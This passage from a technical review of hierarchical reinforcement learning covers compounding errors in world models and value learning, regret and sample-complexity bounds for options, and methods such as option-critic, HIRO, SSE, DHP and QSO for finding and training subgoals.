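On the Libero tasks, a policy with a fixed delay, which acts on an older observation, did about as well as chunking or better. This is partly because human demonstrators pause. In one task, the demonstrator stopped for several steps on reaching a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has already waited. An older observation also predates some of the robot's errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analysed, errors over H steps grow as 2^H for an ordinary policy and as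 (k+1)^(H/k) for one that acts in chunks of k actions. For H = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10³⁰ against 3 × 10¹⁰. The delayed policy has the same bound as the chunked one.

On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues came much closer to the full gain by taking the chunking policy's predictions at randomly varying delays. They think chunking works partly like an ensemble, which combines several imperfect predictors. Most of the benefit evidently doesn't require a shorter horizon, at least in these tasks.

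### Errors in an imagined future

An agent with a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, can plan by imagining outcomes. To look 100 steps ahead, it usually feeds each prediction back into the model as the start of the next one. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most ε and the model can magnify an existing error by a factor of at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

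ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this rate of growth for L above 1. With ε = 1 millimetre and H = 100, the bound is 2.6 metres for L = 1.05. If L = 1, errors neither grow nor shrink, and they add up to 10 centimetres. If L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre. A planner can make matters worse by finding plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

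Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly. If each prediction covers ten steps, the agent needs to chain only 10 predictions, rather than 100, to look 100 steps ahead. They found that the agent chose better actions with this model than with a one-step model.

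A long prediction is harder to make, though, because its result depends on ten actions, and even two possible actions per step give 1,024 sequences. At L = 1.05, chaining ten one-step predictions gives an error of up to 12.6 millimetres, so a direct ten-step prediction improves the bound only if its error is smaller than that. A high-level model's predictions also depend on the low-level policy. Where the robot ends up after "go to the double doors" depends on how the low-level policy makes it walk, so the prediction can become wrong when that policy changes.

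Flat agents can also limit the buildup of errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that many methods that learn from fixed recordings keep their imagined futures short. An agent can also replan by carrying out only the first part of a plan, observing the result and planning again. Each observation replaces the imagined state with a measured one, so prediction errors don't build up over the whole task. But replanning doesn't help the agent judge a goal that lies far beyond its reliable predictions.

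### Errors in value estimates

In TD learning, each value estimate inherits any error in the later estimate it learns from, and may add its own. If each update adds a bias of 0.1 in the same direction and there is no discounting, the estimate 1,000 steps from the goal is off by 100. Using n-step returns divides the number of updates by n, so 10-step returns reduce the accumulated bias to 10.

Park and colleagues tested this mechanism with the chain of states described earlier, which they call a combination lock. Each state has two actions, and the wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. The order of the states and their correct actions are random, so the agent has to memorise them all.

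One experiment compared two versions of DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. One version used 1-step targets and the other used 64-step targets. Both had to learn the same true values, and each trained on the type of data that suited it best. The 1-step version's data included every state and action equally often. The 64-step version's data consisted of 64-action segments that were either all correct or all wrong. Each version trained for five million updates on chains of 256 to 4,096 states.

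As the chain grew longer, the 1-step learner's success rate dropped faster than the other learner's. Park and colleagues then measured two kinds of error. The TD error, which is the gap between an estimate and its training target, was similar for both learners. The value error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value, was far larger for the 1-step learner. It also increased with distance from the goal, as one would expect if bias accumulates.

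A small TD error shows only that neighbouring estimates agree, so someone who watched only the training error could easily miss a large accumulated error. If every estimate in a chain of 4,096 states is wrong by 0.1 relative to the next, the first one is wrong by about 410.

Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave the 1-step learner little or no improvement, while the 64-step learner did much better with the default network. Park and colleagues concede that a 1-step learner with a much larger network and a very low learning rate might still succeed. Even so, their experiment is good evidence that the number of successive updates causes much of the 1-step learner's poor performance.

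This experiment shortens the chain with a flat method. A two-level agent that learns from 64-step stretches would shorten it by the same factor, so hierarchy is only one way to get this benefit.

Repeatedly splitting a route in half can shorten the chain of updates further. *Transitive RL* (2025) learns the value of a long route by combining estimates for two shorter ones. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) combines this idea with n-step returns. To carry information along a 4,096-step route made of 64-step segments, ordinary n-step learning needs 63 successive updates, whereas repeated doubling needs six stages. But doubling doesn't improve the worst-case error bound. If each join can add an error of ε, the total can reach 63ε with either method, because the full route still has 63 joins.

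The combination lock also suited n-step returns because no segment mixed good actions with bad ones, as real recordings often do. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to cross giant mazes that take thousands of steps. With 1-step targets it never succeeded, and in 14 of 15 training runs the average value estimate rose above zero, even though no reward was positive and the true values therefore couldn't exceed zero. It succeeded 38.4% of the time with n = 4 but only 6.1% with n = 64, because longer targets include more of the recorded detours.

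Their own method keeps the 1-step target and adds a check over longer stretches. If a recorded run reached the goal in 300 steps, the best route from the same state should take no more than 300, so the method penalises estimates that imply a longer one. It also penalises estimates that are too optimistic compared with those for earlier states. With 64-step stretches, the humanoid succeeded 75.7% of the time, still using a flat policy.

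## What has been proved about learning with a hierarchy?

Unlike experiments, which test particular learners on particular tasks, a proof can cover every task of a given type. Most proofs about learning with a hierarchy concern problems small enough for the agent to keep a table of all states and actions. These proofs measure learning by regret or sample complexity.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. If the best policy always fetches the mug for a reward of 1, and a robot fails in 30 of its first 100 episodes, its regret is 30. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before its policy is, with high probability, within some margin ε of the best one. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm will do no worse than a stated amount. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better than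 a stated amount on the hardest problems of a given type.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon and K the number of episodes, with a reward of up to 1 at every step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best flat algorithms have a regret of

H · √(S·A·K·H)

and no flat algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. S and A appear because the learner has to try every action in every state. The first H appears because an episode can pay up to H. The H under the root appears because this bound allows the effects of an action to change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner has to study each step separately.

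*Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, starts from a lower bound of about S·A·H²/ε² episodes for learning without a hierarchy. Doubling the horizon H or halving the error margin ε quadruples this number.

### When someone supplies the options

Several proofs assume that good options already exist and that the agent only has to learn when to use them. According to *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021), Brunskill and Li (2014) gave a sample-complexity bound for this kind of learning, and Mann and Mannor (2014) showed that options can make approximate value iteration, a standard way of computing values, converge faster. Fruit and colleagues (2017) found that options can make exploration more efficient in tasks that never end, even if the agent doesn't know beforehand how long each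 option takes or how much reward it earns.

For tasks with a fixed horizon, Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, give a bound that is easy to compare with the flat one. If the agent has O options and makes d high-level decisions per episode on average, its regret is at most about

H · √(S·O·K·d)

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the robot has four primitive actions. Someone gives it four options that last 100 steps each, so d is 10. The regret bound is then √(1,000/10) = 10 times smaller than the flat one. Because the average loss per episode falls as 1/√K, the robot would need one hundredth as many episodes to reach a given average loss.

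The advantage depends on how long the options last. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) shows that d is roughly the horizon divided by the average option length. If the task grows to 10,000 steps and the options still last 100, both bounds grow about 32-fold, and the hierarchical learner's bound stays ten times lower. The hierarchical learner keeps its advantage on longer tasks, but it scales better only if its options get longer too.

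The tenfold figure also needs two large qualifications. First, the simple formula applies only once K exceeds H⁴·S³·O·d, which is more than 10²¹ episodes for the robot in a building with 450 states. The formula therefore compares rates of growth and is little help in predicting real training times.

The second and more serious qualification, which Drappo and colleagues (2024) note, is that the extra H under the root of the flat bound disappears if actions have the same effects at every step. This is true of most buildings, where a door works the same way at step 10 as at step 900. The flat bound is then about H·√(S·A·K), roughly three times smaller than the hierarchical bound in the example. The hierarchical bound can't be tightened in the same way, because options of varying length make the high level's problem depend on the time. A sharper proof might restore the advantage, but this one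 doesn't show that options would help in such a building.

### When the agent has to learn the options too

If both levels learn at once, each one changes the other's learning problem. When the low-level policy changes, what the high level has learned about a subgoal can become wrong, and so can a high-level world model.

The 2023 algorithm by Drappo and colleagues avoids this by learning all the options first and the high-level policy afterwards. But its regret over K episodes grows with K^(2/3) instead of √K. After a million episodes, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000, so a flat learner eventually has lower regret.

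Their 2024 algorithm alternates. It freezes the low level while the high level learns, then freezes the high level while the low level learns, and doubles the length of these phases each time. This brings the growth back to √K. If each option lasts at most a fraction α of the task, the ratio of the new bound to the flat one is

C₁ · √(O·d/(A·H)) + C₂ · √(O·α³)

The first term is the cost of learning to choose among options, and the second is the cost of learning the options themselves. C₁ and C₂ measure how badly the policies tried during learning cover the states that the best policies visit. In the most favourable case, both equal 1. With four actions, four options and 1,000 steps, the ratios are then:

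| Length of each option | High-level decisions | Options given | Options learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 500 steps | 2 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

When the agent has to learn the options, very long ones lose most of their advantage, because each is nearly as hard to learn as the whole task. Options of intermediate length do best, and with 100-step options the bound is still about a sixth of the flat one. But the coefficients C₁ and C₂ can be very large. If the policies reach some important state only once in 1,000 episodes, the coefficients could approach 1,000, which is far more than enough to cancel the gain. Drappo and colleagues don't know whether this is a real difficulty or a weakness of their proof.

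They also assume that the best way to carry out each option on its own is part of a best policy for the whole task. For example, a taxi's best route from A to B doesn't depend on the next passenger. The assumption fails when the nearest door leaves a robot badly placed for the next room, as in the earlier example.

The number of options matters as well. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which the high level's sample complexity is proportional to the number of options and inversely proportional to (1 − gⁿ)³, where g is the discount factor and n is the length of an option. With g = 0.999 and ten-step options, the shorter horizon reduces the number of samples by a factor of almost 1,000. But if the agent has four actions and needs a separate option for every ten-step sequence, it has 4¹⁰ options, or about a million. The high level then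 needs about 270 times as many samples as a flat learner, so hierarchy reduces the number of samples only if most of those sequences can be left out.

### Savings from repeated rooms

Wen and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner can learn in far fewer episodes when the same subproblem occurs many times. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Drappo, Robert and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wen and colleagues' regret bound is proportional to M·√L for a building with L different types of room, the largest of which has M states. For the 450-state building from earlier, M·√L is 450 if the whole building is treated as one room, 90 if it is divided into five identical rooms of 90 states, and about 201 if the five rooms are all different. Measured in episodes, the savings are 25-fold for identical rooms and fivefold for different ones, the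 same as in the calculation by Hengst and colleagues.

This saving doesn't depend on the horizon, and Wen and colleagues' bound still grows with H^1.5. Their algorithm only has to know which parts of the building are alike, and it doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. The guarantee is also weaker than most because it bounds average regret over problems drawn from a known distribution, not worst-case regret.

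Drappo, Robert and colleagues studied agents that learn at both levels and receive a single reward for ending an episode at the goal. Their algorithm knows the map of rooms in advance. It estimates how likely the low-level policy is to reach each door and uses these estimates to plan a route. The estimates start out optimistic so that the algorithm tries every useful door. When they compare their bound with a flat one, the horizon cancels out. Their bound is better if, roughly, the building has more rooms than the number of room types multiplied by the number of exits per room. With four exits per room, that means more than four rooms if there is one room type, or more than 16 if there are four.

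In the paper's experiments, the agent had to cross a row of identical rooms, with 20 steps allowed for each. The flat and hierarchical learners did about equally well with two rooms, but with more than four, the flat learner never found the goal in the time allowed. The proved regret bound is weaker when even the best low-level policy sometimes misses a subgoal. The algorithm discards everything that happens after a miss, so the bound then includes a term that grows linearly with the number of episodes.

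### An exponential advantage and a permanent loss

Chua and colleagues proved a far larger advantage for one family of tasks. In each task, the agent starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each of W levels. It has a 50% chance of reaching a gate from nearly every leaf, and a slightly higher chance from one leaf. Two exits lie behind the gate, and only one leads to the main reward.

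A learner that knows the best route to the gate only has to find out which exit gives the reward, while one that knows nothing about the tree has to compare all the leaves. On at least one task distribution in the family, the second learner's regret is about 2^(W/2) times larger, or 1,024 times for a tree with 20 levels. Chua and colleagues link this to the experiments by Nachum and colleagues, who traced most of the benefit of hierarchy to better exploration.

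The comparison leaves out the resources needed to learn the hierarchy. In this setting, the agent learns it from earlier tasks that share the same structure, and the bound on those resources grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which is about a million for a tree with 20 levels. The exponential requirement therefore remains, but the agent has to meet it only once and can spread it over many later tasks.

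In the same paper, Chua and colleagues built two tasks where a hierarchical learner gets only half the available reward, even with perfect low-level policies. One resembles a long corridor with a door at every step. Each door opens half of the time, and once the robot gets through any of them, it earns a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. If a door sticks, the best policy is to try the next one, so the robot loses only a step or two on average. The hierarchical learner commits to the first door, and if that door sticks, the robot goes to the end of the corridor and back before trying it again. With a horizon of 1,000, it earns about 500 instead of nearly 1,000.

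In the other task, the robot can reach either of two equally good exits by a safe route of H/2 steps, or take a shortcut that leads almost immediately to one of them at random. The best policy takes the shortcut. A learner that must name one exit as its subgoal takes the safe route and again loses half the reward.

More training would not help with either problem, and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Letting the robot reconsider at every step would solve the first problem, as in the grid example by Liu and Jing. To solve the second, the robot would need a subgoal such as "either exit".

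### A dispute over the minimum number of episodes

Robert and colleagues proposed a lower bound for agents that learn to choose subgoals and to reach them at the same time. Let the building have R rooms with M states each, and let O be the number of subgoals. If the high level makes d decisions and each allows the low level h steps, the agent needs at least about

max(M·O·A·h², R·O·d²) / ε²

episodes. The first expression is the cost of learning to move within rooms, and the second is the cost of learning to move between them. The harder of the two jobs sets the minimum, so a good hierarchy divides the difficulty evenly. Both expressions contain O, which is another reason to keep the number of subgoals small.

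This bound also suggests a limit to how well hierarchy scales. As a building gains rooms, the second expression eventually dominates, after which the ratio between the flat and hierarchical bounds stays constant. In tests on mazes with 4 to 1,024 rooms, the hierarchical learner had little advantage with 4 or 16 rooms and a large one in the bigger mazes.

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, proved an upper bound that conflicts with this. When the total reward is at most 1, their algorithm needs only about

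M·A·d²·h² / ε²

episodes, however many rooms there are. Suppose each room has nine states, four exits and four actions, and takes five steps to cross. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the supposed minimum overtakes the number that Jonsson and colleagues prove sufficient at about 225 rooms. Both can't be true of the same problem.

Jonsson and colleagues attribute the conflict to different assumptions. In their setting, actions have the same effects in every room and the agent knows how the rooms connect. Once it can predict its movements inside a room, it can calculate where each subgoal leads without trying it in every room. They think the part of the lower bound that grows with R applies only to agents that have to learn where subgoals lead by sampling. Drappo, Robert and colleagues, who include the three researchers who proved the lower bound, also say that it assumes an unknown map and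 more general rewards. The two results are therefore probably compatible, but the lower bound doesn't cover every goal-conditioned hierarchy.

Jonsson and colleagues also assume that near-perfect low-level policies have nearly the same consequences as perfect ones. This can fail when, for example, a room has one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.99. A low-level policy that always takes the second exit gets 99% of the best possible score, but it leaves the robot in a completely different place from the one predicted at the high level. In every example known to meet their conditions, the best low-level policy is certain to end in one particular state.

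The hierarchical algorithm's bound is R times smaller than the one for a comparable flat algorithm, where R is the number of rooms. Most of that reduction comes from reusing what the agent learns in one room, and the flat algorithm has no information that the rooms are alike. The comparison also doesn't prove that the flat algorithm is worse, because both bounds are upper bounds and the flat algorithm may do better than its own. With rewards throughout the episode, the hierarchical bound is smaller only if R exceeds h², where h is the number of steps it takes to cross a room. If crossing a room takes 20 steps, there must be more than 400 rooms.

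Jonsson and colleagues simulated buildings with 4 to 324 rooms. The number of episodes their algorithm needed to certify its policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm needed fewer episodes in small buildings but became too slow to run at 121 rooms.

### Does a longer task need more samples at all?

The flat lower bound of S·A·H²/ε² makes long tasks look hard to learn largely because it measures success by a fixed margin of reward, ε. If each step can give a reward of 1, a margin of ten points is 10% of the maximum total in a 100-step task but only 1% in a 1,000-step task. If the learner instead has to come within 10% of the maximum whatever the task's length, ε grows with the horizon H, and H cancels out of the bound.

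Researchers can make the comparison fairer by limiting the total reward to 1, however long the task lasts. In Jonsson and colleagues' analysis, this alone reduces the flat algorithm's sample complexity from a multiple of H⁴ to a multiple of H². Stronger results, known as horizon-free bounds, remove nearly all of the remaining growth. In 2021, Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du proved that a flat algorithm can achieve a regret of about

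√(S·A·K) + S²·A

where H enters only through logarithmic factors. Their result requires actions to have the same effects at every step. A longer episode then gives the learner more chances to observe those effects, which offsets the greater number of decisions it has to get right.

The horizon-free bound for flat learning considerably weakens the case for hierarchy. Drappo, Robert and colleagues compared their learner with a flat bound that grows with √H, although their setting also has a total reward of at most 1 and action effects that don't change over time. Their hierarchical bound is smaller than the horizon-free bound only if the number of rooms exceeds the number of room types times the number of exits times H. With one room type, four exits and 100 steps, the number of rooms needed for hierarchy to have the smaller bound rises from about four to about 400. A better low-level learner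 might recover part of the difference.

Horizon-free bounds show that a long horizon doesn't by itself force learning to take many more episodes. Long tasks can still be hard in practice. The bounds count episodes, and an episode of 1,000 steps takes ten times as long as one of 100. Longer tasks often have more states too, as in Park and colleagues' combination lock. The bounds also don't cover a neural network trained by TD learning, which may fail on a long task even when its data contain everything needed to solve it.

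### When shorter segments hide the answer

Shortening the horizon can also remove information that the agent needs. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct three small tasks in which an agent can't identify the best policy from recordings cut into fixed-length segments, even with unlimited data.

In the first, an early choice determines the final reward, but every segment starts after the choice. Suppose our robot takes one of two keys at reception and finds out only at the kitchen door whether it fits. If every segment covers only the walk in between, the two keys look equally good.

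The second task changes the agent's objective. At each of 11 steps, the agent can take a reward of 1 or decline it. Taking even one reward triggers a penalty of 100 at the end of the task. An agent that counts only the rewards within those 11 steps will take them all and expect a total of 11. Its true total is −89, whereas declining every reward would have given it 0. Increasing the penalty can make this gap arbitrarily large.

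In the third task, the two choices lead along different paths, but the paths look identical in the agent's representation of the states. The states that would distinguish them are outside every segment.

Nidadala and Guthi list n-step returns and hierarchical methods among the ways of shortening a horizon, but their proofs don't show that all such methods fail. The value estimate at the end of an n-step return can carry information about a later penalty back to the previous segment. An agent can in principle work out the consequences of each choice if it can observe the full state, including which key it holds, and every step of the task appears in some segment. The danger is greatest when a designer splits the recordings into segments and also discards the information that connects them. In a hierarchy, this could happen if the subgoal "reach the kitchen door" leaves out which key the robot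 should be holding when it gets there.

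## Where do good subgoals come from?

Many of the proofs above assume that someone has already supplied good options. Finding the best ones can be harder than solving the task without them. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves a precise version of this for value iteration, a planning method that updates the value of every state in repeated passes. In each pass, information about the goal travels back one step, so planning for a robot 1,000 steps from the kitchen takes about 1,000 passes. Adding an option that leads from the halfway point to the kitchen reduces this to about 500.

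Jinnai and colleagues studied two problems about options that each start in exactly one state and end in exactly one state. The first is to find the smallest set of options with which value iteration finishes within a given number of passes. The second is to choose at most k options so that value iteration finishes in as few passes as possible. Both problems are NP-hard even when actions are deterministic, whereas value iteration without options takes time polynomial in the number of states.

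To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose every office in a building opens onto one or more corridors, and every corridor leads to the lobby in two steps. Each office is then three steps from the lobby and needs three passes. An option from a corridor straight to the lobby cuts this to two passes for every office on that corridor. To get every office down to two passes with as few options as possible, the planner has to find the smallest group of corridors that together reach all the offices. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

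Settling for a nearly optimal set of options helps only if outcomes are certain. Then an efficient algorithm can find a set at most about log n times larger than the smallest one, where n is the size of the problem, and no efficient algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. If outcomes are random, then under a standard assumption no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than adding every candidate option. Choosing options one at a time can also go wrong, because the best single option may not belong to the best pair.

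Jinnai and colleagues say that their approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the task, so the algorithms are useful mainly for judging other methods. The proofs also leave out the computation needed to work out where each option leads. They concern worst-case planning time, and an option that speeds up planning may not speed up learning. In practice, researchers use rules of thumb to find options, or train the options along with the rest of the agent.

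### Subgoals from a map of the states

The most intuitive rule of thumb is to use bottlenecks, such as doorways, as subgoals. In the version by Şimşek and Barto (2009), the agent builds a graph that links each state to the states it can reach in one action. It finds the shortest paths between all pairs of states and counts how many pass through each state. States with unusually high counts become subgoals, and the agent trains an option to reach each one. If a single doorway joins two rooms of 90 positions each, all 90 × 90 = 8,100 shortest paths between them pass through it, while hardly any pass through a corner.

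A weakness of the count is that it weights all destinations equally, so the door of a large storeroom gets a high score even if no task ever takes the robot there. In an open hall, no position scores much higher than the others.

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) used the graph differently, through a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entries give the number of neighbours of each state, and it has −1 wherever two states are linked. Some of its eigenvectors assign each state a number that changes slowly from one state to the next. For a corridor with four positions, the slowest-changing one, apart from a constant, is roughly

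(−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65)

An option that moves the robot towards higher values of the eigenvector takes it to one end of the corridor, and reversing the signs gives an option for the other end. Other eigenvectors divide the space more finely. These options tend to carry the robot across large parts of the building, which helps it explore even where there are no doors.

Jinnai and colleagues tested options of both kinds on small grids. In an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, the best options started close to the doorways, and bottleneck options needed close to the minimum number of passes. The test favoured the rules of thumb, because each could propose four options and the researchers reported the best subset. Still, the result suggests that NP-hardness need not matter much in a building with clear doorways.

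Both methods need a map of the states, which the agent must build by exploring. It must then learn to reach each subgoal. Bacon, Harb and Precup point out in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) that in the worst case this takes as much work as learning the entire task.

### Learning the options from the task's reward

Bacon and colleagues' option-critic method avoids a separate search for subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options. Each option has a policy and a termination function, and the agent trains both on the task reward.

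After every step, the agent updates its estimates of how much reward will follow. It then adjusts the current option's policy to make actions with higher estimated values more likely. Finally, it adjusts the probability of stopping in the state it has just reached, in proportion to

−(Q(s, o) − V(s))

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 0.8 and choosing afresh is worth 0.6, the difference is 0.2 and the option becomes less likely to stop there. If continuing is worth only 0.5, the option becomes more likely to stop.

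Bacon and colleagues compared option-critic with two flat learners in a four-room building. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal. The option-critic agent had learned the original task at about the same rate as the flat agents, but it adapted to the new goal faster. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals.

Option-critic with eight options outscored DQN, a flat learner, in three of four Atari games. This is weaker evidence for hierarchy because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, option-critic's training objective had an extra term that kept its choice of actions varied.

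### How options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also found that options trained this way tend to get shorter. The reason is clearest when the agent always chooses the option with the highest value. V(s) then equals the highest Q(s, o), so continuing an option can never be worth more than choosing again. Training leaves the best option's probability of stopping unchanged and raises it for every other option. As the value estimates fluctuate, different options become the best, and the probability of stopping gradually rises. Eventually each option may last a single step, which makes the agent effectively flat and the options unnecessary.

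Options tend to disappear when an agent learns them only to maximise reward. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that a flat policy can already be optimal, so the agent loses no reward by shortening its options.

In the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the difference in value between continuing the current option and choosing again. If the current option is worth 0.595 and the best is worth 0.600, the difference changes from −0.005 to +0.005, so the agent learns to continue. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) develops a similar idea, the deliberation cost, which sets how much better another option must be to justify switching. Both remedies add a preference for long options that the task's reward doesn't contain, and someone has to decide how strong that preference should be.

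If the preference is too strong, the agent may never switch. One option can also take over without such a preference. If it does slightly better than the others early in training, the high level chooses it more often, so it gets more practice and improves further while the others hardly learn. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a single option can contain the best policy for the whole task. Jinnai and colleagues had to restrict the options in their problem because the best option would otherwise be the complete solution.

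Some methods instead reward options for behaving differently from one another. This prevents the options from becoming identical, but they may still not help with the task. For example, a robot that needs to reach the kitchen could learn to spin, crouch and walk backwards without getting any closer to it.

### When the low level keeps changing

In agents that use subgoals, what the high level has learned also goes out of date as the low level improves. Suppose the high level sets a subgoal of moving two metres forward for a robot that can barely walk, and the robot manages only half a metre. The agent stores the subgoal, the result and the reward. Once the robot walks well, the same subgoal would take it the full two metres, but the agent would still learn from the old record that the subgoal achieves little.

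The agent could discard old records, but then it would need far more new trials. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) instead change the request in the record. Their method, HIRO, looks for a subgoal that would make the current low-level policy issue the motor commands that the robot actually issued. It chooses the subgoal g with the smallest value of

Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g)‖²

where aᵢ is the recorded command at step i, and μ(sᵢ, g) is the command that the current low-level policy would give in the same state. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, it might replace "two metres forward" with "40 centimetres forward". The stored result then fits the request again, although none of the ten candidates may fit well.

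Hierarchical Actor-Critic (Levy et al., 2019) uses a simpler rule than HIRO: it replaces the original subgoal with the state the robot reached. If the robot moved half a metre, the record lists moving half a metre as the subgoal. The high level learns as if the low level were already perfect, so its records stay valid as the low level improves. HIRO's corrections fit only the current low-level policy, so the agent has to keep recalculating them.

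Recording every request as a success removes impossible requests from the record. If the high level's subgoal is to walk through a wall and the robot stops in front of it, the new record describes a successful walk to the wall. Hierarchical Actor-Critic therefore tests some subgoals. During a test, the low level acts without random exploration, and the high level receives a penalty if the robot misses the subgoal.

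### Subgoals that the robot cannot reach

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewriting failures as successes is seriously harmful at the high level. The agent keeps choosing subgoals it cannot reach and needs many more decisions to make progress, so each decision gets too little credit for success.

The SSE method plans a path of waypoints to each subgoal on a graph of positions, using Dijkstra's algorithm. If the robot reaches the subgoal, the agent stores the reward and the episode continues. If it misses, the episode ends, and the agent stores the original request with a return of zero, along with a second record that gives credit for the last waypoint the robot reached. This way, the high level can learn that the robot can't reach the kitchen yet but can reach the double doors.

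Punishing every failure could make the agent too cautious, so SSE adds a separate exploration policy. This policy aims for the final goal a third of the time, the subgoal that currently looks best another third, and a rarely visited part of the map the rest of the time. SSE also makes unreliable places look farther away to the planner. If the failure rate at the end of a link is above 20%, SSE multiplies the link's length by five times that rate. A failure rate of 40% doubles the length, and the planner looks for a detour.

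Hwang and colleagues tested SSE on nine simulated tasks, including mazes in which a four-legged robot has to collect keys before it can finish. SSE did better than all seven rival methods. On the task with two keys, it eventually needed only three high-level decisions. It failed to learn that task at all when the researchers restored the usual rewriting of failures.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether hierarchy itself helps, because the main tests did not include an ordinary flat agent. Two of the competing methods have no high-level policy, but they still plan over a graph. The count of three decisions also understates the planning involved, since Dijkstra's algorithm chooses all the waypoints in between. SSE also requires advance knowledge of which features of the state make up a goal, such as the robot's position on the map.

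A planner can also avoid unreachable subgoals by checking them before the agent acts. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *DHP*, object to choosing subgoals by estimated distance, because the estimates are often wrong and depend on how well the current policy moves. Their method, Discrete Hierarchical Planning, instead tests whether the low-level policy can reach a subgoal by simulating the policy for eight steps in a learned world model and checking whether the final state is similar enough to the subgoal.

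The planner proposes a state roughly halfway to the goal, then splits each half the same way until every piece passes the check. A route of 64 steps needs three rounds of splitting to reach pieces of eight steps. While the robot acts, the planner only has to split the part nearest to it, so the number of splits needed to find the next subgoal is proportional to the logarithm of the route's length.

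During training, each piece that passes the check earns a reward of 1. The value of a split is the lower of the values of its two halves, multiplied by a discount factor for every further level of splitting. With a factor of 0.9, a route that needs one split has a value of 1, one that needs two levels has a value of 0.9, and one with an impossible piece has a value of 0. If the planner added the two values instead of taking the lower one, it could earn a reward by placing the "halfway" state right next to the start, which would make one half trivial and leave the other as hard as the original task.

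In a maze of 25 rooms, which the agent saw only as images, the results over 100 test runs were:

| Method | How it acts | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC-Director | Two levels, without the halving planner | 9% | 379 |
| GCP | Plans by halving, using estimated distances | 82% | 158 |
| LEXA | Flat policy trained in a world model | 90% | 70 |
| DHP | Plans by halving, using reachability checks | 100% | 74 |

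The most informative comparison is with LEXA, the flat baseline, which DHP beats by ten percentage points with routes of about the same length. GC-Director, which shares much of DHP's architecture, fails almost completely. In this maze, then, adding a second level hurt performance unless the agent had a good way to choose subgoals. Sharma and colleagues did not vary the size of the maze, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage over LEXA would grow with the horizon.

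The reachability check is only as accurate as the world model and similarity measure it uses. DHP also learned to put a simulated two-legged walker into a requested pose, but it struggled with a four-legged robot. A single image of the goal doesn't show how fast the body should be moving, so a state can match the image while the body is moving at the wrong speed.

### How long a subgoal should last and what it should specify

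Many agents choose a new subgoal at fixed intervals. This prevents options from shrinking to a single step, but tasks rarely divide into equal parts. Opening a door may take 15 steps and crossing a corridor 400. With an interval of 25 steps, a robot may have to keep the subgoal "open the door" for ten steps after the door is open. Dividing its training recordings at fixed intervals causes the same problem, because a segment can begin halfway through one movement and end halfway through the next. Learned termination could put the boundaries in better places, but it brings back the risk that options shrink to a single step.

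*Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses fixed-length segments in training for this reason, but its method, QSO, chooses a new option at every step when acting. When the agent instead kept each option for 13 steps, its success rate fell from 68% to 54% in a giant maze and from 70% to 14% on a task with two cubes. The options are still useful as a compact description of where to go next, even though the agent doesn't hold them for multiple steps.

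QSO mainly addresses what such a description should contain. The description should give the outcome of a segment but not the particular movements, so that a clumsy recording and a skilful one can be examples of the same option. It must also keep every distinction that matters for control. Formally, if the agent gives two target states the same code in some state s, the same actions must be best for reaching both from s. Some earlier methods violate this because they build the code from a value function. A target two metres to the left and one two metres to the right may have the same value, but the robot has to move in opposite directions to reach them.

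Finally, the code should discard distinctions that don't matter. The subgoal "two metres to the left" requires much the same leg movements anywhere in the building, so the robot can learn them from examples in every room. If the subgoal is instead a complete state with exact coordinates, each room looks like a new problem.

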